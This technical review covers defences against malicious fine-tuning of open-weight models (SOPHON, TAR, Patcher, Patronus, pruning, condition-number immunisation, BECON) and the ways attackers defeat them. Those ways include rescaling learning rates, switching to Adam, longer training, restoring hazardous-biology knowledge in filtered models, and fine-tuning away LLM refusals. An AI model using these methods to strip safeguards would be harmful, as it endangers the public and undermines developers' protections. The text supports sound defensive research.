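A function-preserving reparameterisation changes a network's weights without changing any of its outputs. In Z = abX, dividing b by 10 and multiplying a by 10 leaves Z the same. Such a change can affect how the network responds to training, though not how much information its outputs contain. If training starts at (a, b) = (0, 1), one step of size 1 brings ab to 1. If it starts at (0, 0.1), which gives the same output, that step brings ab only to 0.01, and the attacker would need a step size of 100 to reach 1.

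Rosati and colleagues built a larger version of this example using Pythia-160M, a small language model, to sort news articles into four topics. They set one matrix in the head to zero, so that every article produced the same features, and multiplied the layer below by a scale s. They then attacked the model by retraining only the zeroed matrix.

| Scale s | Median updates to reach 70% accuracy | Test accuracy after 500 updates |
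|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 85.3% |
| 0.25 | 6 | 84.3% |
| 0.05 | 51 | 80.0% |
| 0.02 | 306 | 83.1% |
| 0.01 | not within 500 | 31.4% |

The single update at s = 1 used only one batch of 64 labelled articles. The slow cases result entirely from keeping the learning rate fixed, not from any protection. Reducing the scale to s multiplies the effective learning rate by s², so an attacker who divides the learning rate by s² gets exactly the same run as at s = 1. A protection that only shrinks the target features would have the same weakness. However, the experiment favours the attacker because the layers around the zeroed matrix had already learned this task.

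In a less artificial test, Rosati and colleagues taught BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, to distinguish news topics, then trained it to forget the difference between two of them. Its accuracy on those two fell from 91.7% to 53.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Estimates from a simple decoder showed slightly less information about the topic in its last encoder layer than in the same layer of a randomly initialised network. Yet the model relearned the distinction in 252 updates on average, while the random network still had not learned it after 1,000. In one run, a change that preserved the model's function reduced the number of updates needed from 280 to 25.

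The scrubbed model did relearn the news topics more slowly than a pre-trained BERT-Tiny that had never learned them, which needed 75 updates, about a third as many. The comparison is rough because the unscrubbed model was much worse at the topics the scrubbed one was meant to keep, but it suggests that removing an ability can make a network harder to train than one that never had it.

The most important experiment used Deep Ignorance, a set of language models with 6.9 billion weights each. O'Brien and colleagues built them to test whether filtering dangerous biology out of the training data makes a model harder to misuse. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned two of these models, one trained on unfiltered data and one on strongly filtered data, on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. They ran 293 updates on each model, both as released and after function-preserving changes. The table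 gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Model | On the training questions | On 100 held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9 | 60.0 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Filtered, changed to learn faster | 69.3 | 54.0 |
| Unfiltered, changed to learn more slowly | 61.5 | 42.7 |

The released filtered model learned more slowly, as its developers intended. After the change, the filtered model matched the unfiltered model on the training questions and closed more than half of the gap on the held-out questions. When slowed, the unfiltered model ended up scoring lower than the released filtered model on held-out questions, even though it had trained on all the data.

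The experiment does not fully support Rosati and colleagues' conclusion that filtering may add little or no resistance once parameterisation is taken into account. They did not test an unfiltered model changed to learn faster, so they never compared the two models at their fastest. They also used a single learning rate and a short attack, and 100 questions are too few to establish a six-point difference. The results do show that a gap between two models in their released form can depend heavily on how their weights represent the same outputs.

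### How far the counterexample reaches

The one-weight network is a counterexample to any rule of the form "if the released features contain no information about the label, recovery takes at least N updates", where N is greater than one. It does not show how common such exceptions are. Rosati and colleagues similarly say that filtering and unlearning can still slow an attack, but that the absence of label information alone does not guarantee that they will. They did not test NTL networks either, and most of those still contain class information that an attacker can use directly.

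Recovery must be fast if, at every point of the attack, the squared length of the weight gradient is at least 2μ times the remaining excess loss. With a small enough step size η, the excess loss after t updates is then at most (1 − ημ)ᵗ times its starting value. For ημ = 0.1, 30 updates reduce it from 2.3 to at most 0.1. The condition holds if the weights can correct every combination of output errors reasonably well, regardless of how much information the released features contain.

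This bound is an upper limit on how long an attack takes, but an owner needs a lower limit. The lower limit would have to hold at every point the attack might reach, because fine-tuning changes the features and therefore the Jacobian. It would also have to hold for the version of the weights that trains fastest, among those an attacker can easily construct from the released ones.

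## Training the model against simulated fine-tuning

An owner can prepare a network for fine-tuning by simulating it during training. The owner repeatedly copies the network, fine-tunes the copy on the target domain as an attacker would, and measures how well the copy does. The owner then changes the original network so that the next copy does worse. This trains the network on the target losses after each fine-tuning update, L_T(θ₁), L_T(θ₂) and so on, which the NTL loss leaves out.

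Henderson and colleagues tried this in 2022 on the small language model that learned professions but not gender, and called the method meta-learned adversarial censoring. Their goal, "task blocking", is to make an attacker prefer training a model from scratch. An owner can do this by making fine-tuning require more examples, or by making it converge slowly so that it requires more computation. Deng and colleagues applied the approach to image networks with SOPHON and called its goal non-fine-tunability.

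### What non-fine-tunability means

Let f₀ be the original network, f_θ the protected one, φ a way of fine-tuning, and L_T the average loss on the target domain. A protected network is non-fine-tunable if

L_T(φ(f_θ)) ≫ L_T(φ(f₀)),

so that fine-tuning it gives a much worse result than fine-tuning the original. (The SOPHON paper prints the protected network on both sides, a condition that nothing could satisfy.) Non-transferability, the goal of NTL, is the condition

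L_T(f_θ) ≫ L_T(φ(f₀)).

This is the special case where φ on the left does nothing, because the attacker downloads the protected network and uses it without training it.

The first inequality is weaker than the goal Deng and colleagues state in words, that fine-tuning should take about as much effort as training from scratch, or more. On CIFAR-10, for example, a protected network that reached 70% accuracy would be well below the unprotected one but would still beat training from scratch.

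The term has since spread to language models. *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (2026) uses it for models that should resist unauthorised fine-tuning on any task. It tries to achieve this by concentrating pre-training in a secret subset of the weights.

### One round of SOPHON

SOPHON adapts model-agnostic meta-learning, a method that searches for starting weights from which a network can learn new tasks in a few updates. SOPHON searches for weights from which the network learns the target task badly. Its objective is to minimise

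−E[L_T(φ(f_θ))] + μ · L_S(f_θ),

where the average E runs over ways of fine-tuning and μ sets how much source performance counts. No formula gives the result of fine-tuning, so the training program has to carry it out. Each round has four steps.

1. The program copies the current network and draws an attack at random. The attack keeps the old head or starts a new one, and uses one of five learning rates (10⁻⁶ to 10⁻²) and one of five batch sizes (50 to 250). It always trains all the weights with the Adam optimiser.
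2. The program fine-tunes the copy for 50 updates. After each one, it measures the copy's performance on a separate batch of target pictures.
3. It combines the 50 measurements into one loss, uses that loss to update the original network, and discards the copy.
4. It trains the original network on a batch of source pictures in the ordinary way, to repair any damage.

Deng and colleagues ran 800 rounds on three graphics processors, with each processor running its own simulated attack in every round. This came to 2,400 simulated attacks and 120,000 simulated updates, the same number of updates as in 24 of the full attacks they later used for testing.

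In the earlier network Z = abX, the starting points (0, 1) and (0, 0.1) give the same output and therefore the same NTL loss. SOPHON's objective favours the second, because one simulated update with a learning rate of 1 barely improves the network from there. But an attacker can cancel that advantage by using a larger learning rate. Simulating with a single learning rate would reward this kind of false protection, which is a good reason to draw the rate at random.

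Step 3 involves a shortcut. Moving the original weights also moves the end point of the attack, and the exact gradient has to account for this through every simulated update:

∇_θ L_T(θ_k) = (I − ηH₀)(I − ηH₁)…(I − ηH_{k−1}) ∇L_T(θ_k),

where I is the identity matrix and H_t holds the second derivatives of the attacker's loss at update t. These are expensive to compute for a large network. SOPHON uses the first-order approximation, which drops all the factors in brackets and applies the gradient measured at the copy's weights directly to the original weights.

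The error can be large. Suppose the attacker's loss is ½(w − 1)² and the step size is 0.1. Each update multiplies the distance from the solution by 0.9, so after 50 updates only 0.5% of the initial distance remains. Moving the starting weight by 1 therefore moves the final weight by only 0.005, but under the approximation it moves by 1. With one weight, only the size of the gradient is wrong, but with many weights the distance shrinks faster along some directions than others, so the gradient's direction can be wrong too. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation may reduce accuracy.

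### Losses that stop pushing

Maximising the copy's cross-entropy is the obvious way to make it fail, but it tends to make training diverge. The gradient for the correct label's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives that label, so the gradient grows as the network gets worse. Deng and colleagues show five runs that failed in this way, some with sudden jumps in the loss and others with values too extreme for the computer to represent. The cap in the original NTL loss avoids this problem.

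SOPHON replaces cross-entropy with a loss that the owner can minimise. Inverse cross-entropy is

−log(1 − p),

which approaches zero as the correct label's probability does. Its slope with respect to the correct label's score is p, so the push fades as the network gets worse.

| Probability of the correct label | Push from maximising cross-entropy | Push from minimising inverse cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
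| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

The other loss pushes the network towards giving all C labels the same probability. It is the KL divergence from the uniform distribution to the network's output, and its slope for label i is p_i − 1/C, which is zero once every label has probability 1/C. Deng and colleagues used the two losses more than 200 times and saw no unstable runs.

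The choice of loss also affects what the owner blocks. Inverse cross-entropy needs target labels and suppresses only the task those labels define. An owner could use faces labelled by race to suppress race inference, and might keep the network useful for other tasks on faces. The uniform-output loss needs no labels, and Deng and colleagues expect it to suppress every classification task on those pictures.

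Applying either loss only to the released weights does not make a network hard to fine-tune. A network that labels every digit as the next one up has an inverse cross-entropy near zero, and one that gives every label the same probability has no confident mistakes to undo. To make the network resist fine-tuning, the owner has to apply the losses to the fine-tuned copies.

### SOPHON's results depend on the optimiser

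In the main test, SOPHON limited accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 15.2%, 13.3% and 10.4% after 20 epochs with the three ways of fine-tuning, while NTL had allowed up to 86.7%. Accuracy on ImageNette, the source domain, fell from 99.6% to 96.2%.

The results were similar on other target domains. On MNIST, fine-tuning the protected network reached 11.8% accuracy, compared with 98.4% for a new network. On SVHN, accuracy stayed at 19.6% throughout, which is the share of ones in the test set, so the network was probably classifying every digit as a one. Across five architectures, the highest CIFAR-10 accuracy after 20 epochs was 18.0%.

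All these attacks used the Momentum optimiser. An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, and an attacker can switch optimisers by editing one line of code. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) for five optimisers.

| Optimiser | From scratch, 20 epochs | Unprotected, 20 epochs | SOPHON, 10 epochs | SOPHON, 20 epochs | SOPHON, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 62.2 | 85.0 | 10.2 | 10.6 | – |
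| Nesterov | 62.6 | 84.9 | 10.1 | 10.4 | – |
| Adagrad | 64.2 | 84.6 | 9.9 | 22.2 | 49.8 |
| Adadelta | 64.4 | 87.3 | 17.6 | 56.4 | 78.8 |
| Adam | 63.5 | 89.9 | 10.0 | 50.2 | 75.6 |

With Adadelta and Adam, the attacker ended up 10 to 13 percentage points above training from scratch. For Adadelta, the gain was about 60% of what pre-training would have given without protection.

Deng and colleagues stress that this took 40 to 50 epochs, about ten times as many as the 3 to 4 they count for training from scratch. The attacker did need longer, but also reached a higher accuracy than training from scratch, which levelled off in the mid-60s. Fifty epochs are 12,500 updates, which is not much of an obstacle for someone who wants that accuracy.

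Adam is the most informative case because it is the optimiser SOPHON used in its simulated attacks. The network's accuracy was still at chance after 2,500 updates, 50 times as many as in any simulated attack, but had begun to rise by 3,750.

Deng and colleagues describe the protected network as stuck in a local optimum. A nearly flat region of the loss would explain the difference between optimisers. Momentum and Nesterov take steps in proportion to recent gradients, so they barely move where gradients are tiny. The other three divide each weight's step by the typical size of its past gradients, which largely cancels the effect of small gradients. Training longer with Momentum did not help, as the network was still at 9.9% after 20,000 updates with batches of 50.

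With some optimizer settings, accuracy varied widely between runs. Adagrad averaged 49.8% with a standard deviation of 32 points, and momentum with a learning rate of 10⁻² averaged 39.2% with a standard deviation of 35. This suggests that some runs stayed near chance while others recovered most of the accuracy. An attacker can repeat the fine-tuning and keep the best network.

In several other runs, accuracy fell to about 1%, far below chance, so these networks were systematically choosing wrong labels. This fits inverse cross-entropy, which favors fine-tuned copies that give the correct label a low probability. It also means that the outputs carried some information about the class, though perhaps only a little. For example, a network that could only distinguish animals from vehicles would score zero if it labeled every animal a truck and every vehicle a frog. An attacker could check whether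 the correct label tends to get the lowest score and, if it does, use the lowest-scoring label as the prediction.

SOPHON also works on image generators, at least for a while. Deng and colleagues took a diffusion model, which generates images by predicting and removing noise, and trained it to predict zero noise on faces. Its error on faces was 0.990 before fine-tuning and 0.705 after 20 epochs, compared with 0.479 for a model trained from scratch. The error was still falling, so longer fine-tuning might have closed the gap.

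### SOPHON in NTLBench

SOPHON did much worse when Hong and colleagues ran it in their own benchmark. Fine-tuning all the weights on 10% of the target training data raised target accuracy from 24.8% to 72.9%. With a new head, it reached 68.5%. Both results were the highest among the five protections tested, although SOPHON was the only one designed to resist this attack.

A serious objection to this comparison is that the network was a poor example of SOPHON even before it was attacked. Its source accuracy was 69.5%, compared with 88.2% under ordinary training, and its target accuracy was well above chance. Fine-tuning on a tenth of the source data raised source accuracy to 83.4%, which suggests that the protection had not finished training. Hong and colleagues write that SOPHON needs an extremely high number of epochs, but they allowed each method at most 50.

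They also tuned each method by its source accuracy and target error before any attack. They therefore chose SOPHON's settings for non-transferability, although its purpose is non-fine-tunability. The task may also have been harder than in the SOPHON paper, because CIFAR-10 and STL-10 share nine of their ten classes. The network had to fail on pictures much like those it was meant to classify.

The 72.9% is therefore weak evidence about how well SOPHON can work under good conditions, but it does show that the protection is easy to get wrong and that an owner who checks only the released network will not notice. Deng and colleagues' own results with Adam and Adadelta are better evidence against the method, because the protected network there had no such fault and the protection still failed.

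### The attacker chooses the attack

SOPHON's objective averages over the attacks that the owner thought to simulate, but an attacker needs only one that works. If nine out of ten attacks leave target accuracy at 10% and the tenth restores it to 80%, the average is 17%. That looks like success, even though an attacker who uses the tenth attack gets 80% accuracy.

The simulation is much shorter than a real attack and covers only some of the choices an attacker could make. The reviewers who accepted the SOPHON paper raised the same concern about untested training methods. The model's owner can simulate more choices, but each addition requires more computation and leaves fewer rounds for the others. How well the approach works therefore depends on how well resistance to simulated attacks carries over to longer and different ones.

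### Longer simulations for language models

Researchers have studied the effect of longer simulations mostly on language models, where the target domain is harmful requests or dangerous knowledge. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, which simulates attacks of up to 64 updates. Lengthening the simulated attacks from 8 to 64 updates made the models more resistant to a 1,000-update attack with data on biological weapons. As with SOPHON, the resistance lasted well beyond the number of updates simulated in training.

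The difficulty is cost, because TAR runs a new simulated attack for every update of the defence. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), published in June, presents a cheaper method called Patcher. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful answers for 300 updates and records the total change in the weights, δ, which it calls the attack vector. It then makes 1,000 defensive updates with that same vector, using the loss

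α · L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L(θ), with α = 0.5,

where L is the cross-entropy on safe answers to harmful requests. The first term trains the model to answer safely even after someone has added δ to its weights.

Patcher trains the model to keep refusing after a simulated attack, so it can use ordinary cross-entropy. SOPHON needs special losses because it trains the model to fail after the attack. Patcher's approach suits language models, which can refuse, but a network that should be unable to infer race from faces has no equivalent safe answer to preserve.

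Patcher repeats the cycle 15 times, for 4,500 simulated updates and 15,000 defensive ones. Running a new 300-update attack before each defensive update would have taken 4.5 million simulated updates. Patcher took 2.25 hours, compared with 1 hour for ordinary safety training. However, reusing each vector for longer weakens the defense. The attacked model complied with 8.8% of the requests in AdvBench, a set of harmful prompts, when Patcher used each vector for 200 updates, and with 18.2% when it used each vector for 1,000.

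Longer simulations helped up to a point. With 50 simulated updates Patcher gave little protection, between 50 and 300 it improved quickly, and after that the gains shrank. The paper supports this with a bound on the relative error in the owner's gradient:

error ≤ η · [M₋ · T_test + M₊ · G · (T_test − T_train)] + smaller terms.

T_train and T_test are the lengths of the simulated and real attacks, and η is the learning rate. M₋ and M₊ measure how quickly the gradients of the harmful and safe losses change as the weights move, and G limits how large the harmful loss's gradient can be relative to the safe loss's. The first term comes from the first-order approximation and remains even if the two attacks are equally long.

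The bound correctly predicts the direction of the effect but cannot account for its size. The test attack had 2,000 updates, so lengthening the simulation from 50 to 300 updates reduces T_test − T_train from 1,950 to 1,700, or by 13%. The measured improvement was much larger. The derivation also assumes that the owner simulates the attack with the attacker's data and learning rate.

The table shows how Patcher performed on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model, when the attack differed from the rehearsal. In the standard attack, 200 of the 1,000 training examples were harmful and the rest were school mathematics problems. Each figure is the percentage of harmful requests that the model fully complied with after 2,000 updates, averaged over three sets of prompts.

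| Attack | Ordinary safety training | Patcher |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples from the simulated collection | 51.1 | 20.9 |
| Harmful examples from PKU-SafeRLHF | 55.6 | 34.6 |
| Harmful examples from Toxic-DPO | 57.5 | 48.1 |
| General instructions in place of mathematics | 48.8 | 42.8 |
| RMSProp optimiser | 55.7 | 44.9 |
| Preference training, first setting | 46.8 | 44.6 |
| Preference training, second setting | 40.7 | 42.1 |

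Patcher cut compliance with harmful requests by more than half when it faced the attack simulated in training, with new examples from the same collection. Its advantage shrank when the harmful examples were unfamiliar, and nearly disappeared under preference training, which teaches the model to favour a harmful answer over its own refusal. A higher learning rate also weakened the defence. The resistance carried over to attacks six times as long as the simulated ones, but much less to a different kind of attack.

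Even the best result may be smaller than it looks, because its size depends on which model judges the answers. The table uses one language model, Qwen3-Max, to judge whether an answer is harmful. With that judge, Patcher reduced compliance under the rehearsed attack by 59% relative to ordinary safety training. With four other models as judges, the reduction was only 22% to 27%. Patcher still came first with every judge, and a human check of several hundred answers agreed reasonably well with Qwen3-Max.

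TAR did worst in the same comparison, with 88% compliance under the rehearsed attack. This figure needs the same caution as SOPHON's in NTLBench, because the Patcher experiments gave TAR only 250 defensive updates to match the other methods' training budgets. That may have been too few for TAR to work.

### Patronus and the size of the budget

*PATRONUS* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) reuses SOPHON's scheme to stop Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator, from producing pornography. The two papers share several authors. Patronus protects both the module that removes noise and the decoder that turns the result into a full-size picture.

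The owner first trains the decoder to produce a nearly blank image whenever its input comes from an unsafe picture. This puts the filter inside the weights, so an attacker cannot remove it by deleting a few lines of code. The owner then trains both parts against simulated attacks of 20 updates, using the first-order approximation and a loss that pushes unsafe outputs towards zero. At each step, the program also recalculates how much weight to give safety and ordinary picture quality, so that neither improves at the other's expense.

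Li and colleagues fine-tuned the noise-removing module on 200 captioned unsafe pictures and measured the result by CLIP score, which rates how well a picture matches its prompt. An entirely black image scores about 15 on their unsafe prompts. With two earlier protections, ESD and SafeGen, the score rose above 30 within ten updates, and with ESD it took only one. With Patronus, the score stayed at about 17.5 for 500 updates.

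Li and colleagues then looked for the point at which Patronus fails. It held against attackers with fewer than 2,000 pictures and 500 updates, but beyond that it occasionally produced unsafe images. They conclude that Patronus makes an attack require ten times as much data and 25 times as much computation.

Those ratios compare Patronus with the earlier protections, which fail after fewer than 20 updates on 200 pictures. The extra fine-tuning that Patronus requires is tiny compared with training from scratch, since training Stable Diffusion took hundreds of thousands of updates on a vast collection of pictures. Patronus is therefore far from non-fine-tunable by the standard that Deng and colleagues set for SOPHON.

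Some of the tests also stopped too early to show where an attack would end. In one, Li and colleagues assumed the attacker had already restored the noise-removing module, and they fine-tuned only the decoder. With Adam, the decoder's error on unsafe pictures fell from 0.409 to 0.032 in 40 updates and to 0.019 in 50. The pictures were still unusable at 0.019, compared with an error of about 0.003 for the unprotected decoder. But the error had dropped by about 40% in the last ten updates, and the published curve ends at 50.

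## Making the released weights a poor starting point

Simulated attacks protect a network mainly against similar attacks. Some defences instead change the network in ways that should hamper any fine-tuning on the target domain. An owner can delete weights that the target domain would need, or reshape the loss around the released weights so that gradient descent progresses slowly from there.

### Pruning

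Pruning a network means setting many of its weights to zero. Engineers usually prune to make networks smaller and faster, but Ding and colleagues prune to make them less useful on the target domain. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, on USPS digits and removed its smallest weights. Heavy pruning made the network less helpful for learning other digit datasets, presumably because the remaining weights held little besides what USPS required, though mild pruning sometimes made it more helpful. Heavy pruning by size alone also ruined accuracy on USPS, so the full method chooses during training which weights to remove.

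The training loss is

L = L_S − min(β, α · L_T) + R,

where the first two terms are the source error and the capped target error from the simplest version of NTL. R is the Fisher ratio, which falls as the target classes blur together. Halving every feature leaves R unchanged, because it divides distances by distances. The owner therefore cannot lower R just by shrinking the features, a change that an attacker could cancel with a larger learning rate. The proof that some network blurs the classes completely is weaker than it sounds. It pairs each training picture of one class with a picture of the other and gives both the same features, which places no constraint on the new pictures an attacker brings.

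Ding and colleagues use the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) to combine pruning and training. ADMM keeps two copies of the weights, W and Z, and a running total U of the differences between them. Each round has three steps.

1. Gradient descent changes W to lower the loss plus a penalty, (ρ/2)‖W − Z + U‖², which keeps W close to Z.
2. Z becomes W + U with every entry moved towards zero by λ/ρ. Entries smaller than λ/ρ become exactly zero. With λ/ρ = 0.1, for example, 0.35 becomes 0.25 and 0.06 becomes 0.
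3. U grows by W − Z, so a lasting disagreement between the copies pulls harder in the next round.

A weight survives only if the loss keeps pulling it away from zero. The source term does this for weights needed on the source, while the other two terms work against weights that help on the target. The rounds stop when the loss converges or when 99% of the weights are zero.

Ding and colleagues report an average SLC-AUC of −0.54, where a negative score means the attacker would have done better starting from random weights. The twenty VGG-11 digit pairs in their main comparison average about −0.40 and the twenty ResNet-18 pairs about −1.1, so the −0.54 is probably an average over a different selection of results. Four of the VGG-11 scores are positive.

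| Source and target | NTL | Pruning |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN to SYN-D | 1.52 | 0.51 |
| SYN-D to SVHN | 1.49 | 0.50 |
| MNIST to MNIST-M | 1.36 | 0.16 |
| SVHN to MNIST-M | 1.37 | 0.01 |

SVHN and SYN-D both contain coloured digits, and Ding and colleagues suggest that this similarity makes it hard to stop knowledge transferring from one dataset to the other. With ResNet-18, the only positive score was 0.33, from SYN-D to SVHN.

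Negative scores make the average look better than it is, because an attacker can always train from scratch instead. With every negative score counted as zero, the VGG-11 average is 0.06, still far below the averages for NTL (1.04) and CUTI-domain (1.27).

Pruning also worked on harder images. Ding and colleagues removed 80% of the weights from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNette, with ImageWoof, a set of ten dog breeds, as the target. Accuracy on ImageWoof was 43.7%, compared with 64.8% for a network trained on it directly, while ImageNette accuracy fell only from 83.3% to 81.7%. With ImageWoof as the source and ImageNette as the target, target accuracy was 68.7% instead of 83.3%, but source accuracy fell more, from 64.8% to 58.6%.

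### Regrowing the missing weights

The pruned weights are still in the file as zeros, and an attacker can change them like any other number. Ding and colleagues say they fine-tune the whole network, but they do not report whether the zeros could change. They also do not test any attack designed to restore the pruned weights.

If the zeroed weights stay fixed, the attacker trains a network with as little as 1% of its connections, which may be too few to learn the target task. If the zeroed weights can change, the gradient for each one is the output of the unit below it times the error signal from the unit above it, so a weight between two working units can grow back from the first update. But a unit that has lost all its connections may receive no error signal and pass none on, like the network Z = abX when both a and b are zero.

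An attacker can avoid such dead ends by giving the missing weights small random values. With 99% of the weights replaced, the result would be close to a new network, though the surviving source weights could help or get in the way. This would probably bring the negative scores up towards zero. Whether they would rise well above zero depends on how much information the surviving weights hold about the target, which nobody seems to have measured.

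ArchLock, another defence from 2024, changes the network's architecture instead. As Hong and colleagues describe it, the method searches for an architecture A that does badly on the target even with the best possible weights w:

maximise over A: min over w of L_T(A, w).

Fine-tuning cannot get around this, because the inner minimum already covers every setting of the weights. However, the search only approximates that minimum, and the attacker can change the architecture by adding layers or copying the useful ones into another network.

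### Curvature and the condition number

Other defences leave the architecture largely unchanged and make gradient descent slow. They use the Hessian, a table of the loss's second derivatives, which records how quickly each slope changes as the weights move. A large value means the loss curves sharply in some direction, so a big step there overshoots. The condition number κ is the Hessian's largest singular value divided by its smallest. In a bowl-shaped loss, these are the strongest and weakest curvatures.

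Consider a loss with two weights:

L = ½(w₁² + w₂²/κ).

The curvature is 1 along w₁ and 1/κ along w₂. Any step size above 2 makes w₁ overshoot further with every update. A step size of 1 brings w₁ to zero in one update but multiplies w₂ by 1 − 1/κ each time. At this step size, gradient descent needs 44 updates to shrink w₂ to 1% of its starting value if κ = 10, and 4,603 if κ = 1,000.

Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, propose that owners raise κ for the forbidden task and lower it for the permitted one. They rely on a standard bound for bowl-shaped losses,

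‖w_t − w*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ · ‖w₀ − w*‖²,

where w* is the best solution and w_t the weights after t updates.

The theory covers a linear feature extractor, which multiplies each input by a matrix θ, and an attacker who trains a linear head on the result with squared error. Up to a constant, the attacker's Hessian is θᵀKθ, where K = XᵀX summarises how the target inputs X vary. An immunised extractor makes κ much larger on the target than it would be with the raw inputs, which serve as the from-scratch baseline. It does not make κ larger on the source, and it leaves source performance about the same.

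Suppose K is diag(4, 1) for the source and diag(1, 4) for the target, so κ = 4 for both. With θ = diag(1, 2), the source Hessian becomes diag(4, 4), with κ = 1, and the target Hessian becomes diag(1, 16), with κ = 16. If both domains had the same K, no choice of θ could give them different values of κ.

K does not depend on the labels. If an owner wants to block race inference but allow another task on the same faces, the two tasks have the same inputs and therefore the same Hessian, so in this linear setting any θ that slows one also slows the other. The method needs target pictures that vary along different directions from the source pictures.

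To find θ, the owner adds two terms to the source loss. One term falls as the target's condition number rises, and the other falls as the source's condition number falls. Zheng and colleagues prove that, with small enough updates, each term used alone moves its condition number in the intended direction, but they have no such guarantee for the two terms together.

On house-price data, the method raised the target's κ 19-fold and cut the source's to about 5% of its original value. On pairs of digit tasks, it raised the target's κ about sixfold on average and cut the source's to 15%. Zheng and colleagues divide the change on the target by the change on the source, which gives 356 for houses and 70 for digits. Most of the 70 comes from making the source easier, which does not hinder the attacker.

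### Deep networks

Zheng and colleagues also immunised two networks trained on ImageNet, a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT). The target was either a set of car models or Country211, in which the network must tell where a photograph was taken. The table gives the factor by which each condition number changed, followed by ImageNet accuracy.

| Network and target | Target κ | Source κ | ImageNet accuracy, before and after |
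|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, cars | × 2.4 | × 0.70 | 68.2% → 62.4% |
| ResNet-18, countries | × 3.3 | × 0.40 | 68.2% → 65.0% |
| ViT, cars | × 7.9 | × 0.32 | 81.8% → 82.8% |
| ViT, countries | × 20.9 | × 0.70 | 81.8% → 83.2% |

New heads for the car task learned more slowly on the immunised networks than on networks from the other methods compared. The condition numbers are rough estimates because each comes from groups of 100 pictures. A group that small gives at most 100 non-zero singular values, fewer than the number of features, so the estimate can miss the weakest directions.

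The attacker in this experiment trained only a linear head, but an attacker with the weights can retrain every layer. Immunisation altered only the last two blocks of the ResNet and the last block of the ViT, so the earlier layers kept their original weights.

Even for a linear head, a high condition number slows only some algorithms. Least-squares regression has an exact solution that a computer can calculate directly, without gradient descent. If θ is invertible, as in the example above, θ loses no information, and the best head on the immunised features makes the same predictions as the best head on the raw inputs.

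### Why steep slopes defeat a high condition number

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) point out another gap in the argument in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*. The bound used by Zheng and colleagues is an upper limit on the remaining distance. A high κ makes this limit fall slowly, but the distance itself can shrink much faster during an attack.

We can see how in the two-weight loss by comparing two starting points that both have a loss of 1, with κ = 1,000 and a step size of 1.

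| Start (w₁, w₂) | Length of the gradient | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (1.41, 0) | 1.41 | Loss is zero after 1 update |
| (0, 44.7) | 0.045 | Loss halves after 347 updates |

The condition number is the same for both starting points, but the attack is slow only from the one in the flat direction. To slow an attacker, the owner therefore also needs small gradients around the released weights. Nguyen and colleagues call a region with such small gradients a plateau.

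They support this with a lower limit on the loss that remains. Let E_t be the excess loss after t updates, g_i the gradient at update i, η the step size and σ_max the strongest curvature. For κ > 2 and step sizes from 1/(κσ_max) up to 2/σ_max,

E_{t+1} ≥ (1 − 1/κ)^{3(t+1)} · E₀ − c · Σ (1 − 1/κ)^{3(t−i)} · ‖g_i‖²,

where c = (η − 1/(κσ_max))(1 − 1/κ²) and the sum runs from i = 0 to t. (The paper starts the sum at 1, which leaves out the first update and makes the inequality false for the first row of the table.) After one update, the limit is 0.995 for the start in the flat direction, where the true loss is 0.998. For the steep start it is about −1, which guarantees nothing.

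A plateau, where gradients are small, is a weak defence on its own because an attacker can take larger steps. Sharp curvature in another direction makes those larger steps unstable. In a bowl-shaped loss, one update lowers the loss by at most η‖g‖², so an attacker who keeps the step size η below the stability limit of 2/σ_max lowers it by less than 2‖g‖²/σ_max per update. But the theorem assumes a bowl-shaped loss and plain gradient descent on the full dataset. Adam can cross some plateaus quickly, as it eventually did with SOPHON.

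### Testing plateaus on language models

Nguyen and colleagues turn this into a training method for language models, BECON. One term in its loss penalizes how much one small gradient step would improve the model on harmful data. Two more terms stand in for the condition number of the Hessian, which is too large to compute for a model with billions of weights. For these terms, BECON splits a batch of harmful examples into small groups and computes a gradient for each. Training then makes the shortest gradient shorter and the longest one longer.

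The main test simulates a company that fine-tunes Llama-2-7B for a customer whose 1,000 examples include 200 harmful ones. The table shows the percentage of the fine-tuned model's answers to malicious prompts that a moderation model flagged.

| Customer's task | Ordinary safety training | Curvature terms only | Plateau term only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 23.9 | 20.1 | 10.4 | 3.7 |
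| Film reviews | 36.3 | 12.5 | 13.1 | 11.2 |
| News topics | 34.6 | 13.6 | 15.9 | 13.6 |

On mathematics, the curvature terms did little without the plateau term, as the theory predicts. On the other two tasks, the curvature terms alone did slightly better than the plateau term and almost as well as both together. The curvature terms also work by changing the lengths of gradients, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of curvature from that of slope. A direct adaptation of the method by Zheng and colleagues gave scores of 27.8, 38.6 and 38.0, all worse than ordinary safety training.

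BECON was much less effective when the attacker held the weights and used only harmful data. After five epochs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the model gave harmful answers to 1.0% of the prompts. Raising the learning rate increased this to 34.3% at 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 47.9% at 10⁻⁴. At the original rate, the figure was 27.5% after 20 epochs and 50.2% after 50. In another test, an attacker who trained every weight on 100 harmful examples reached only 5.9%, but that attack stopped after five epochs. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning without preventing it.

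### Sharper curvature with the same outputs

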